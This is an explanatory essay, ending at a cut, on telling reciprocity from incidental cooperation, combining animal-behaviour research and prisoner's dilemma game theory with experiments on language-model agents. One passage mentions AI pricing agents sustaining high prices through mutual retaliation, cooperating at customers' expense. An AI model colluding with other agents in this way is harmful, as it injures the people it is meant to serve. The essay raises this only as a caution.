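# How to tell reciprocity from incidental cooperation in AI agents

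## What reciprocity is and what can be mistaken for it

Reciprocity is helping that depends on the help received in return. Biologists use the idea to explain why unrelated animals feed, groom and defend each other. Researchers now also study it in AI agents, which are programs that choose actions for a user or a company. Many of these agents run on large language models, and they increasingly deal with each other. Agents can also benefit each other without reciprocity, when each does what it would have done regardless of the other's help. This is called incidental cooperation, and an observer can easily mistake it for reciprocity.

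Suppose two agents play a game for a hundred rounds. In each round an agent either cooperates, which helps the other, or defects, which helps only itself. If both cooperate every time, we can't tell from those rounds what each would have done if the other had stopped cooperating. Both might have stopped too, or one might have kept cooperating to the end.

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, came close to testing this case. They had small open language models play a hundred-round game under two conditions. In one, the model faced the same opponent throughout and saw the history of their play. In the other, the model was told that its opponent would change, and the opponent it faced had no memory. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, cooperated in every round of both. It also scored 300 points in both, or three per round, which a cooperator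 earns only when the opponent cooperates too. The memoryless opponent therefore cooperated a hundred times in a row, and it couldn't have been responding to Qwen's earlier moves. It is less clear whether Qwen was reciprocating, because it never met a defection, and an agent that copies its partner's last move would have left the same record.

In the human experiment that Gao and Raffo used for comparison, people did cooperate less when their partners changed. Cooperation averaged 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones, as expected if some cooperation depends on the prospect of repayment. The more direct test is to make the partner stop cooperating. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, switched opponents' strategies in the middle of a game and found that language models responded within a few rounds. Such a response is evidence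 of contingency, meaning that the partner's earlier behaviour causally affects the agent's.

Knowing whether an agent reciprocates has practical uses. A cheat can exploit an agent that cooperates regardless of what its partner does, for as long as the two keep meeting. An agent that responds to its partner is harder to exploit, but it may stop cooperating when a less cooperative partner arrives. The distinction also matters for collusion. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, warns against treating more cooperation as safer in itself, since agents may cooperate at other people's expense. Pricing programs that keep prices high because each would retaliate against a cut pose a different problem from programs that never learned to undercut, even if customers pay the same.

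### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The biologist Robert Trivers introduced the modern idea of reciprocity in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). Help between relatives was by then easier to explain, because relatives share genes. Help between strangers was harder to explain, because it seemed to harm the helper and benefit a competitor. Trivers used a model to show how natural selection could still favour such help, provided that it also selected against cheats, the individuals that take help and give none back.

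Ten years later Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton recast the problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to *The Reciprocity Controversy* (Carter, 2014), biologists soon came to equate reciprocity with that game. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R = 3. If both defect, each gets the punishment P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T = 5 and the cooperator gets the "sucker's payoff" S = 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), but two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3.

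A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a single round. Repeated rounds can provide one if the partner responds to the player's earlier moves. The best-known responsive strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A selfish player benefits from cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner only if another round is likely enough.

Call that probability *w*, the same after every round. Tit-for-tat looks back only one move, so at any moment it is either about to cooperate or about to defect, and a best reply can treat each of those two situations the same way whenever it comes up. That leaves three plans to compare: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate, starting with a defection. Their expected totals are:

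- always cooperate: R + *w*R + *w*²R + … = R/(1 − *w*)
- always defect: T + *w*P + *w*²P + … = T + *w*P/(1 − *w*)
- alternate: T + *w*S + *w*²T + *w*³S + … = (T + *w*S)/(1 − *w*²)

Cooperation does at least as well as constant defection when R/(1 − *w*) ≥ T + *w*P/(1 − *w*). Multiplying by (1 − *w*) and rearranging gives *w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 2/4, or one half. The same comparison with alternation, multiplied by (1 − *w*²), gives R(1 + *w*) ≥ T + *w*S, so *w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds. Both conditions must hold, so the threshold is two thirds, which corresponds to a game that lasts three rounds on average.

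| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

In the middle row, constant defection is already no longer worthwhile, because it scores well in one round and then gets only 1s. The alternator avoids those 1s. It scores 5, accepts 0 in the next round to bring tit-for-tat back to cooperation, then scores 5 again.

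The calculation assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. If both players know, a selfish player has nothing to lose by defecting in the final round. Both can foresee this, so the threat of retaliation also disappears from the round before, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this backward induction.

The threshold also determines only when cooperating with a responsive partner is worthwhile, and gives no reason to be responsive oneself. Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that a player who always cooperates scores the same against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does. Either would score 300 over a hundred rounds. Their scores differ only when they meet a defector. Over a hundred rounds against a constant defector, the unconditional cooperator scores 0 and the defector scores 500. Tit-for-tat loses the first round and then defects too, scoring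 99 to the defector's 104.

Carter argues that once everyone in a population cooperates, selection no longer favours the ability to detect and punish cheats, and cooperation that began as contingent can become unconditional. The animals' everyday behaviour need not change while this happens. The same could presumably happen in AI agents that train only among cooperators.

### The forms reciprocity takes

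*Reciprocity* (Schweinfurth and Call, 2019) distinguishes three rules that an animal might follow. One is direct reciprocity, in which A helps B because B helped A. Norway rats do this in experiments where one rat moves a platform that brings food to another. When the roles reverse, as much as six days later, the second rat gives more food to a partner that fed it than to one that did not. An AI agent would be following the same rule if it shared data only with agents that had shared data with it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) looks for this rule in 25 language models by measuring how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and how often it cooperated after its partner had defected. A large difference between the two rates suggests direct reciprocity, but when both players adapt, an agent's earlier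 moves also influence the partner's moves that it later seems to respond to.

In indirect reciprocity, A helps B because B helped somebody else. Some reef fish do something similar. Small cleaner fish eat dead skin off larger "client" fish and can cheat by biting living tissue, and Carter notes that clients avoid cleaners they have seen cheating. The AI version needs a reputation system. In the CoopEval experiments that Tewolde describes, agents met new partners and saw how those partners had recently behaved. On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation), six language models averaged 0.072 without this information, 0.321 with it, and 0.587 when they played the same partner repeatedly. The models' cooperation evidently responds to the setting, but we can't tell from these averages which rule any one model was following.

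Generalised reciprocity is looser still. A helps B because someone helped A, no matter who. Female rats do this too, although they give over 20% more food to the individual that helped them. An AI counterpart would be an assistant that grants a stranger's request more readily because its log shows that a third party did it a favour.

Across these rules, agents also differ in how they respond to a bad partner. *Reciprocity in group-living animals*, by Schino and Aureli, distinguishes partner control from partner choice. In partner control, an agent stays with the same partner and rewards its cooperation or punishes its defection. In partner choice, it directs help to whichever partners offer most and leaves the others. A client fish can chase a cleaner that bites, or swim away from it. A purchasing agent could shrink its next order from a supplier that delivered late, or switch to another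 supplier. Both responses count as reciprocity, since help given depends on help received, but they leave different evidence. Schino and Aureli argue that biologists who looked only for a favour returned soon after one was received were testing only for partner control, and so underestimated how common reciprocity is.

*What is reciprocity?* (Guevara Beltran, Ayers and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 85 cooperation researchers and found little agreement about what counts as reciprocity, but high agreement that unconditional transfers do not.

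### What can pass for reciprocity

The simplest thing that can be mistaken for reciprocity is a by-product benefit, which occurs when an agent acts for its own benefit and happens to help others. A bird that joins a flock lowers its own risk of being eaten and its neighbours' risk too. An AI agent that stores a large file on a shared server for its own later use may speed up every other agent that needs the file. Two agents can benefit each other in this way indefinitely without either taking any notice of the other.

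Pseudoreciprocity is harder to spot because the helper does invest in the partner. It helps because the partner's self-interested behaviour will then benefit it, so it doesn't need to enforce a return. For example, a plant spends resources on fruit, and a hungry animal eats the fruit and later drops the seeds somewhere else. The plant doesn't withhold fruit from animals that failed to spread its seeds before. Similarly, a coding agent might repair another agent's software library because it uses the updates that the other agent will keep publishing for its own purposes.

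Even this textbook example is open to dispute. Carter objects that a tree with poor fruit loses its visitors, so the tree's return is not guaranteed and the animals are exercising partner choice. Conversely, Leimar and McNamara classify Trivers's own animal examples of reciprocity, cleaner fish and alarm-calling birds, as pseudoreciprocity. Such disputes arise partly because a biologist can nearly always think of some by-product that would repay a helper. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, on superb starlings, mentions future breeding positions, mates and resources, and adds that by-product benefits and true reciprocity can exist in the same relationship. Finding a by-product therefore does not rule out reciprocity.

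Help to kin depends on who the partner is. A mother feeds her young because they are hers, and her daughters may later feed their own. AI agents have no genes, but they can have copies. In self-play, where every player is a copy of the same model, an agent may cooperate because it expects its copy to choose as it does. Tewolde reports that language models generally cooperated more when the experimenters gave them a higher score for similarity to their partner. It made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful evaluation or a random control. This kind of cooperation depends on how the partner is labeled, and a partner with the right label could still defect.

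The last case is the unconditional cooperator, which cooperates whatever its partner does. Clear examples in animals are rare, because a preference that looks fixed may have formed through past interactions. Carter notes that in one experiment with captive chimpanzees, a particular animal always pulled a device for the same partner. Its help did not vary with the partner's recent behaviour, but may well have reflected a bond built over years of exchange. Among AI agents, Qwen is a possible example, but nobody defected against it in its hundred rounds, so they don't show whether its cooperation was unconditional.

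Language models seem especially prone to this ambiguity. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people, whose cooperation rates range from 0.20 to 0.50 across prisoner's dilemma studies. No model fell within that range; each was either far more cooperative or entirely uncooperative. A record of play is least informative at these extremes, since an agent surrounded by cooperators never shows how it would treat a defector. Habit can also be mistaken for reciprocity. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), agents' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. Two agents that each tend to repeat their own previous move will produce long runs of both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, even if neither responds much to the other.

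### Dependence and intention

Whether an agent's help depends on its partner's is a separate question from whether the agent intends an exchange or understands that it is taking part in one, but people often confuse the two.

Carter's short guide, *How we define "reciprocity"*, gives the hypothetical example of a plant that supplies carbon to two fungi, both of which supply phosphorus in return. When one fungus stops, the plant sends its carbon only to the other. The plant's response is contingent on what each fungus supplies, and it needs no thought. If the plant had merely been leaking carbon as waste, the fungus that stopped could have kept collecting it. Carter calls the demand that animals keep score and plan for repayment "the calculated reciprocity error", and adds that people seldom meet this standard with their own friends.

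Schweinfurth and Call likewise distinguish an animal's behavioural rule from the mechanism that carries it out. Rats and vampire bats both help those that have helped them, but rats seem to go by their last encounter with a partner, while bats seem to rely on social bonds that form over long periods. Adult humans can keep count of help given and received, and sometimes do, mostly with strangers and business partners.

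With AI agents, people can mistake reciprocal behavior for understanding, or talk about reciprocity for the behavior itself. Tit-for-tat fits in a line of code and responds perfectly to its partner, but it understands nothing. A language model can write fluently about trust while choosing on some other basis. Affonso quotes a reply in which Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates despite a defection in the previous round, citing the long-run benefit to both sides. The reply alone doesn't show whether that reason produced the choice, or whether the model would keep cooperating if the defections continued.

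Understanding still matters because it can change what an agent does in situations its past play doesn't cover, such as the last round of a game. Tit-for-tat copies its partner's previous move, so it cooperates in the last round if its partner cooperated in the round before. An agent that cooperates to be repaid later has no reason to cooperate in the last round. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth, which might reflect a settled preference for cooperating, a habit of copying, or, as Affonso allows, no inclination to reason backwards from the end.

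## Theory: why biologists disagree about whether animals reciprocate

Biologists have looked for reciprocity in other animals since Trivers's 1971 paper, and they still disagree about whether they have found much of it. They often agree about what the animals did, but disagree mostly about what should count as reciprocity. Anyone who tests AI agents for reciprocity has to settle that question first.

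### The case that reciprocity is rare

Hammerstein, in *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* (2003), observed that three decades of research had found only a modest number of examples of reciprocity in animals, and blamed the theory. A repeated prisoner's dilemma keeps two players together with what Hammerstein calls "magic glue". Real animals can take help without returning it and leave before their partners can retaliate.

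The black hamlet, a reef fish, illustrates what might keep partners together instead. Each fish produces both eggs and sperm. Eggs are scarcer, so a fish could gain by fertilising one partner's eggs and then leaving to find another. But hamlets release their eggs in small batches and take turns. A fish that leaves early has fertilised only one batch without providing eggs in return, and it must find a new partner before nightfall. Hammerstein compares this to a drug deal in which the buyer pays for the heroin one portion at a time. On this account the fish stay together because they would do worse by leaving, so a model in which they cannot leave omits the main reason they cooperate.

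Hammerstein also complains that the convincing examples mostly involve quick exchanges, such as impala taking turns to groom ticks from each other's head and neck, whereas the standard models predict reciprocity whether the return comes quickly or slowly. Vampire bats looked like an exception. A bat that finds no blood for two nights running is in danger of starving, and others in the roost may regurgitate some for it. In a 1984 experiment by Gerald Wilkinson, bats were more likely to feed a hungry bat that had fed them before. Hammerstein objects that Wilkinson never tested whether a bat that refused to share would lose its donors. Bats might instead feed each other because they like each other's smell.

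In *Why be nice?*, Stevens and Hauser (2004) argue that cognitive limits make reciprocity difficult for animals. A helper gives something up now and benefits later, and animals discount later rewards steeply. In the model that Stevens and Hauser use, a reward of size *A* that arrives after a delay *D* has a present value of *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. In experiments, *k* was 0.67 per second for pigeons and 0.17 per second for rats, both waiting for food, and 0.014 per month for people waiting for money. A ten-second delay therefore reduces food to 13% of its immediate value for a pigeon and 37% for a rat, while a ten-month delay reduces money to 88% of its immediate value for a person. Animals also count exactly only up to about four, so they would struggle to notice a partner that returned slightly too little. Stevens and Hauser expected reciprocity to be rare in animals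 and of minor importance where it occurred.

Many biologists still think reciprocity is rare in animals other than humans. Leimar and McNamara describe the issue as unsettled but see a growing tendency to prefer explanations other than reciprocity. Mathew (2024) takes the view that it is rare in *Why reciprocity is common in humans but rare in other animals*. Arizona State University's *Reciprocal cooperation is not just a game* reports one explanation of the difference, from Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd, which is that people have third parties who can judge between them.

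### Carter's four objections

In 2014, Carter replied to the sceptics that reciprocity seems rare mainly because researchers narrowed its meaning. Trivers had used the term broadly. After Axelrod and Hamilton, many biologists looked for tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma, and when they didn't find it, they concluded that animals seldom reciprocate. Carter objects to four of the requirements that researchers added to the definition.

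The first is calculation. In their list of necessary abilities, Stevens and Hauser assume that an animal works out each exchange with general-purpose intelligence. Carter points to birds that remember for months where they hid food in thousands of places, although general tests of memory and patience would suggest that they couldn't. Natural selection can produce an ability specific to one task, and it may have done so for exchange. If so, we can learn little from blue jays' failure to cooperate in a laboratory game about what they do with real companions. In a 2005 paper with Fiery Cushman, Stevens and Hauser accepted that reciprocity should appear where evolution had overcome the mental obstacles.

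Sceptics can still say that some kinds of reciprocity need a good deal of thought. Hammerstein raises the problem of attribution, which is working out whether a partner that failed to help was unwilling or unable. An animal that can't tell will abandon good partners whenever they are ill. Yet Hammerstein also describes how an animal could control a partner with hardly any thought. A driver whose petrol pump doesn't work soon drives to another, and an animal that gives up on unrewarding tasks will give up on an unrewarding partner too. This tendency is enough for reciprocity as a rule of behaviour, but it wouldn't satisfy a biologist looking for a special adaptation against cheats.

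Carter thinks the second requirement, a quick response to a single partner, excludes most human friendships. Friends tolerate imbalances they wouldn't accept from strangers, and somebody who insists on repaying a favour at once may seem to be ending the relationship. Animal relationships may work the same way, with grooming early in the week strengthening a bond that leads to shared food days later. *Precise time-matching in chimpanzee allogrooming does not occur after a short delay* (2018) reports that chimpanzees didn't match each other's grooming times. This is evidence against exact tracking of favours, but it doesn't rule out the slower kind of exchange.

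The presence of other partners can also affect how much reciprocity a test finds. Carter describes an experiment in which capuchin monkeys could let each other take food. When the researchers tested them in pairs, the amount one monkey shared predicted how much the other shared back. In groups of three, this link was weaker, and the quality of existing relationships was the best predictor. A test restricted to recent exchanges would have found more reciprocity in the pairs, although the monkeys in groups of three may just have been basing their sharing on a longer history.

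The sceptics have a stronger answer here, because a theory is harder to refute the longer the delay it allows, and a bond could rest on mutual liking, as Hammerstein suggested for the bats. Carter concedes that we can learn little about causes from a correlation between help given and help received. Anyone who explains help by a long-term bond therefore needs to say what would weaken the bond, and then test whether it does. If a partner could stop giving for a year and still receive as much help as before, that help would not be reciprocal on any timescale that matters.

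Carter's third objection is to the demand for proof that the helper suffers a temporary loss. Tim Clutton-Brock argued in a 2009 review that no supposed case of animal reciprocity had shown a net loss of fitness, meaning lifetime reproductive success, at the time of helping. Critics had not accepted lost energy, lost time or even a higher risk of death as sufficient evidence of such a loss. Carter calls the demand a paradox. If reciprocity works, helping increases lifetime fitness, so a biologist who looks for a loss of lifetime fitness is looking for cases where reciprocity has failed.

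To apply this demand, biologists must also decide what counts as helping. Male songbirds on neighbouring territories often become less aggressive towards each other as they grow familiar. In playback experiments, male song sparrows retaliated against neighbours that had seemed to intrude and left other neighbours alone. Some biologists would not call this reciprocity because holding back from a fight costs too little. Carter replies that costs are always relative to the alternatives, and that one could equally describe the birds as rewarding restraint or punishing intrusion.

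However, it would be wrong to drop the cost requirement altogether, and this is where Carter's argument is weakest. An act can have a short-run cost without causing a loss over a lifetime. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points in that round, even if cooperating earns it more over the whole game. Leimar and McNamara's strict definition includes this short-run cost, since it requires that a cheat could gain immediately and that partners respond by withholding help. Without such a temptation, an agent would help whether or not its partner responded, so reciprocity wouldn't be needed to explain the help. In experiments with AI agents, researchers set the payoffs, so they know the size of the temptation in points, but they can't assume that the agent is trying to earn points.

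The fourth objection concerns the line between returns that a helper has to enforce and returns that arrive as by-products. Carter thinks this line is often a matter of wording. Richard Connor, who introduced the term pseudoreciprocity, accepts that hamlets divide their eggs into batches to influence each other, but he doesn't call it reciprocity, because a cheat gains nothing in the short term when the eggs come in batches. Whether a cheat gains depends on whether one counts a single batch or the whole evening as the interaction.

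Lions raise a similar difficulty. When intruders approach, some lions lead the defence and others lag behind. A male that loses the territory may lose all his offspring, so he may do better defending it alone than letting everyone hang back. A female may lose only some of hers, and defending alone could be her worst outcome. Carter asks whether the males would then be performing pseudoreciprocity and the females reciprocity, even though they are doing the same thing.

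A sceptic could reasonably answer yes. If those payoffs are right, a male should charge even when his companions have lagged before, while a female should become more reluctant. The two explanations predict different reactions to a cheat, which a biologist can look for. Carter has shown that labels based on payoffs are often unhelpful, but there is still a difference between help that responds to a partner and help that doesn't.

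### Predator inspection

The longest argument over by-products is about sticklebacks and guppies that swim up to a predator. They do this in pairs or small groups, presumably to find out how dangerous the predator is. The fish in front runs the greater risk, and the one behind can learn from what happens.

In 1987 Manfred Milinski claimed that sticklebacks handle this risk by playing tit-for-tat. Lee Dugatkin repeated the experiment with guppies, and Dugatkin and Alfieri describe the method. Each fish swam in a tank with a mirror. When the mirror stood parallel to the tank, the reflection swam alongside the fish like a cooperating companion. When the mirror stood at an angle, the reflection fell behind and veered away like a defector. The fish approached the predator more closely with the parallel mirror, and Milinski and Dugatkin took the difference as evidence of a strategy like tit-for-tat.

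The claim requires inspection to have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that inspection brings a benefit *B* to both fish, whichever of them goes, and has a cost *C*, which they split if they go together. If both go, each gets *B* − *C*/2. If only one goes, it gets *B* − *C* and its companion gets *B*. If neither goes, both get 0. Dugatkin and Alfieri's condition for a prisoner's dilemma is that *C* is greater than *B*, and *B* is greater than *C*/2. With *B* = 3 and *C* = 4, for example, a fish gets 3 if only the other goes, 1 if both go, 0 if neither goes and −1 if it goes alone.

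If *B* rises to 5, a lone inspector gets 1, which is better than the 0 it gets if nobody goes, so a fish benefits from inspecting even without a cooperative partner. Nobody has settled which case applies to real fish. *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test* (2023) treats inspection as a volunteer's dilemma, in which one inspector is enough to inform the whole group. That model predicts that each fish will volunteer less often in a larger group, but the guppies volunteered more often. Carter doubts that any of these games fits, since a fish can choose any distance and speed and adjust both as it goes.

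Critics also offered an explanation that involves no strategy. David Stephens and colleagues proposed in 1997 that each fish is drawn towards the predator and also wants to stay near a companion, which would be enough to produce the mirror results. The fish is free to swim forward while its reflection keeps level, but is drawn back when the reflection drops back. Some critics added that fish make similar movements when no predator is present, although Dugatkin found that inspection in another species did depend on a predator.

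This explanation accounts less well for partner preferences. Carter cites several studies in which fish had favourite inspection partners, including *Tit for Tat* (Milinski, Külling and Kettler, 1990), which describes sticklebacks as "trusting" a cooperating partner. A fish that only wants to be near some companion has no reason to prefer one that kept up with it before. The preference requires the fish to recognize each other. *Three-spined sticklebacks recognize familiar individuals by facial recognition* supports the idea that they can, but mentions another recent study that found no such recognition.

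Connor suggested in 1996 that a fish might remember which companions are bold and go with them. A bold fish would be bold whatever its partner did, so the partner would be taking advantage of a fixed trait. Some evidence supports this. *Evolution of non-kin cooperation* measured how cooperatively wild guppies inspected and found consistent differences between individuals in seven of eight populations. In one of them, differences between individuals accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. Carter regards the choice between calling partners "bold" and calling them "cooperative" as a matter of wording, because a fish that favours companions that kept up with it is rewarding them either way.

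The mirror experiments alone can't show whether Milinski or the critics are right, because the companion's behaviour and its position changed together. A better test would give a fish two companions, one that had kept up with it before and one that hadn't, and have each swim in exactly the same place on the next visit. If the fish approached the predator more closely with the one that had kept up, it would be responding to past help. If it approached equally closely with both, its wish for company would be enough to explain its behaviour.

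### Reciprocity by degrees

In *Reciprocity versus pseudo‐reciprocity* (2023), Carter argues that biologists should place relationships on two continuous scales instead of sorting them into one kind or the other. Responsiveness is how far an animal's help responds to its partner's behaviour, and interdependence is how much the animal benefits from the partner's survival or reproduction in any case. A relationship can have a good deal of both. For example, an animal that saves a companion's life makes the companion more willing to return the favour and keeps it able to do so. The helper may also benefit from having another animal to watch for predators.

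The two can combine. Suppose a helper loses 2 by helping and its partner gains 5. The helper gets back 30% of its partner's gain because it benefits from having the partner around. It recovers 1.5, so the remaining 0.5 has to come from somewhere else, such as the partner's help in return. If a larger favour takes 4 from the helper and gives the partner 7, the helper recovers 2.1 and is short by 1.9, so it has more reason to care whether the partner helps in return. This fits Carter's point that larger investments can increase the need for responsiveness.

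On this view, tit-for-tat is an extreme case. Carter's blog post *New paper* explains that the model assumes complete conflict and no interdependence to test whether reciprocity can work where cooperation is hardest. It was not meant to describe ordinary relationships. AI agents can also be interdependent. Two agents that work for the same company may both gain when either succeeds, and each may still give more help to a colleague that helps it.

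This argument improves the old question of whether animals reciprocate, because a researcher who finds a response to a partner's behaviour now has to ask how large it is. A sceptic could fairly object that the old question becomes too easy to answer, since almost any relationship will contain a little reciprocity. A small response needn't be what keeps the cooperation going, and Carter admits that the two quantities will often be hard to estimate.

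### Why an unbroken record cannot decide

Measuring a response to a partner requires the partner's behavior to vary. Three simple rules show why. The first is to cooperate unconditionally, and the second is tit-for-tat. The third is win-stay-lose-shift, which Stevens and Hauser describe as a learning strategy. It repeats the last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs (5 or 3) and switches if it earned one of the two lower ones (1 or 0). Here it starts by cooperating.

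| Last round | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only the partner defected | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Only the agent itself defected | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Both defected | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

If two agents follow the same rule, whichever of the three it is, both cooperate in the first round. That puts them in the top row, where all three rules lead to cooperation again, so they stay there. Because each rule predicts the same record, an observer who began by thinking the three rules equally likely should still think so, however many rounds are played.

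The problem also arises in games with more than two moves. *Super-additive cooperation* (2024) models players who can transfer any amount to each other. Two players who each give somewhat more than they last received will gradually reach full cooperation. Once there, they look the same as two players who always give everything.

A single mistake can distinguish the rules, because each leads to different moves in the next round. Suppose that one agent defects by accident after a long run of cooperation. Two unconditional cooperators keep cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake, because each copies the other's last move. With win-stay-lose-shift, the agent that made the mistake has earned 5 and defects again, while its partner has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

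An experimenter can deliberately change an established partnership instead of waiting for a mistake. The table below shows what each explanation predicts if the partner starts defecting although it could still help, if a stranger with no history replaces the partner, or if the partner stays but can no longer return help and otherwise behaves as before.

| Explanation of the agent's help | Partner starts defecting | Stranger replaces partner | Partner can't repay |
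|---|---|---|---|
| By-product benefit | Continues while the act still benefits the agent | Continues | Continues |
| Pseudoreciprocity | Continues while the partner's self-interested behaviour still benefits the agent | Continues if the stranger offers the same benefit | Continues while that benefit lasts |
| Help to kin or copies | Continues | Depends on whether the stranger is kin or a copy, or seems to be | Continues |
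| Unconditional cooperation | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Generalised reciprocity | Falls if the agent now receives less help overall | Starts at a level set by help from others | Falls if the agent now receives less help overall |
| Reciprocity through partner control | Falls: tit-for-tat stops, win-stay-lose-shift cooperates every other round | Starts afresh, then follows the stranger's behaviour | Falls, unless the agent makes allowances |
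| Reciprocity through partner choice | Moves to a better partner if there is one | Depends on how the stranger compares with other partners | Moves to a better partner if there is one |

No single column separates all the rows. An agent that keeps helping a defector could be an unconditional cooperator, but it could also be helping a copy of itself or doing something that benefits it anyway. An agent may stay with a poor partner only because it has nowhere else to go. The last column is the hardest to interpret, because a sophisticated reciprocator may excuse a partner that can't help. Pied flycatchers, for example, seem to excuse a neighbour that didn't help them drive off an owl because it was absent.

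A drop in helping after a partner defects can also have causes other than reciprocity. When two sticklebacks approach a predator and one drops back, the other is in more danger and might turn round for that reason alone. Similarly, a coding agent might stop work on a shared project after its partner stops contributing because the project is no longer worth finishing. To attribute the change to reciprocity, an experimenter has to keep the immediate value of helping the same and change only what the partner did before.

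## Records of who helps whom, among animals and among AI agents

Such experiments are difficult with wild animals, so most evidence about exchange comes from observation. Biologists watch a group for months and write down who groomed, fed or defended whom. The logs of AI agents are similar records, and researchers have begun to analyse them in similar ways.

### Comparing pairs and following events

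A biologist can analyse such a record in two ways. The first is to add up the help that went each way between every pair of animals over the whole study, then check whether animals gave most to the companions that gave them most. The second is to follow events in time and check, for example, whether A is more likely than usual to groom B in the few minutes after B has groomed A.

The two analyses can give different results. Suppose A grooms B for an hour every Monday and B grooms A for an hour every Thursday, while A and C groom each other for only ten minutes a week. The totals match within each pair, but a test for grooming returned within half an hour might find none between A and B.

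Studies that compare pairs of animals have often found that help given correlates with help received. Schino and Aureli describe three meta-analyses that together cover dozens of primate species. In these analyses, primates tend to groom most the companions that groom them most, and grooming also correlates with support in fights and food sharing. Studies of ravens, coatis and several other animals have found similar correlations. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* puts the number of species with evidence of some reciprocal exchange at over 160.

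Tests of whether animals repay help soon after receiving it have found much less evidence of reciprocity. Japanese macaques gave the most grooming to the partners that groomed them most, but researchers found no sign that a macaque was more likely to groom a partner that had just groomed it. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* likewise describes little evidence that apes repay each other quickly, but considerable evidence of exchange over longer periods.

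The result of a timing test depends on how long the researcher waits for a return. Many studies assumed a window, from 20 seconds for vervet monkeys to about two weeks for vampire bats. Others measured how long an animal that had been groomed remained unusually likely to groom back, which was two minutes for common marmosets, four and a half for mandrills and seven for tufted capuchins. These animals immediately returned only 7 to 35% of grooming bouts. The correlation across pairs remained when the researchers left out the bouts that were returned immediately.

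Wei, Qi and colleagues (2012), in *Market Powers Predict Reciprocal Grooming in Golden Snub-Nosed Monkeys (Rhinopithecus roxellana)*, found that the monkeys reciprocated 29.7% of grooming bouts, often for a different length of time. Females also groomed males more than males groomed females. An animal might repay grooming with some other service, which a record of grooming alone would miss, so an imbalance like this needn't mean that one side is cheating.

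Schino and Aureli point out that a timing test detects only partner control, in which an animal repays each bout. A correlation across pairs reflects both partner control and partner choice, in which an animal favours its most generous companions, because either would make the totals match over months. Since the correlation remains without the quick returns, Schino and Aureli attribute most of it to partner choice. They suggest that animals could keep track of favours through emotions, with each favour making the recipient slightly fonder of the giver and so more likely to help it later.

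Schino and Aureli assume that the effect of a favour fades steadily and is negligible after the measured window. But an effect too small to detect after one bout can add up over hundreds of bouts, which is how their own emotional accounting would work. Excluding quick returns also doesn't rule out any of the other reasons two animals might help each other equally. To separate choice from control properly, researchers need experiments that allow or prevent a change of partner.

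### How time together can look like exchange

The simplest of those other reasons is that some pairs spend more time together. Suppose every animal in a group grooms whichever companion is beside it, always for three minutes per hour, and pays no attention to what it receives. Four pairs might then produce this record:

| Hours the pair spends together | Minutes A grooms B | Minutes B grooms A |
|---|---|---|
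| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 120 | 120 |
| 80 | 240 | 240 |

The correlation between grooming given and grooming received is exactly 1, although no animal is responding to any other. If one animal in the last pair had stopped grooming, its partner would still have groomed it for 240 minutes. Dividing each total by the hours the pair spent together gives three minutes per hour in every case, which leaves no differences between pairs to correlate.

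Time together can also distort the result of a timing test. Suppose A and B are together for two hours of a ten-hour day, and each starts one grooming bout per hour while they are together. Averaged over the whole day, B grooms A 0.2 times an hour. But just after A has groomed B, the two are together, so B's rate is once an hour. B therefore seems five times as likely as usual to groom A after being groomed. The effect disappears when this rate is compared with B's rate at other times when the two are together, which is also once an hour.

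Schino and Aureli describe computer simulations in which animals that interact with whoever is nearby also end up with matching totals. In one of these models, however, animals that helped their neighbours lost out to selfish ones that never helped, while animals that helped their best partners could compete with the selfish ones. This is a reason to doubt that real animals help based on proximity alone, because natural selection should have removed those that did. The argument is weaker for AI agents, because a company can deploy an agent that helps whoever is nearby and keep it running for years, even if others take advantage of it.

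Correcting for time together can also remove real reciprocity. If an animal stays near certain companions because they groom it, the time they spend together is partly a result of reciprocity, and a researcher who divides it out will underestimate how much the animals respond to each other. Kinship and friendship also make grooming records hard to interpret. In *Whom to Groom and for What?*, Roubová, Konečná and colleagues (2015) found that 17 female Barbary macaques reciprocated grooming but also directed it up the hierarchy, and that kinship and friendship affected their grooming. Two sisters may groom each other equally because they are related, without either responding to the other's grooming. It is less clear whether to correct for friendship, since past grooming may have made the animals friends.

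### Vampire bats

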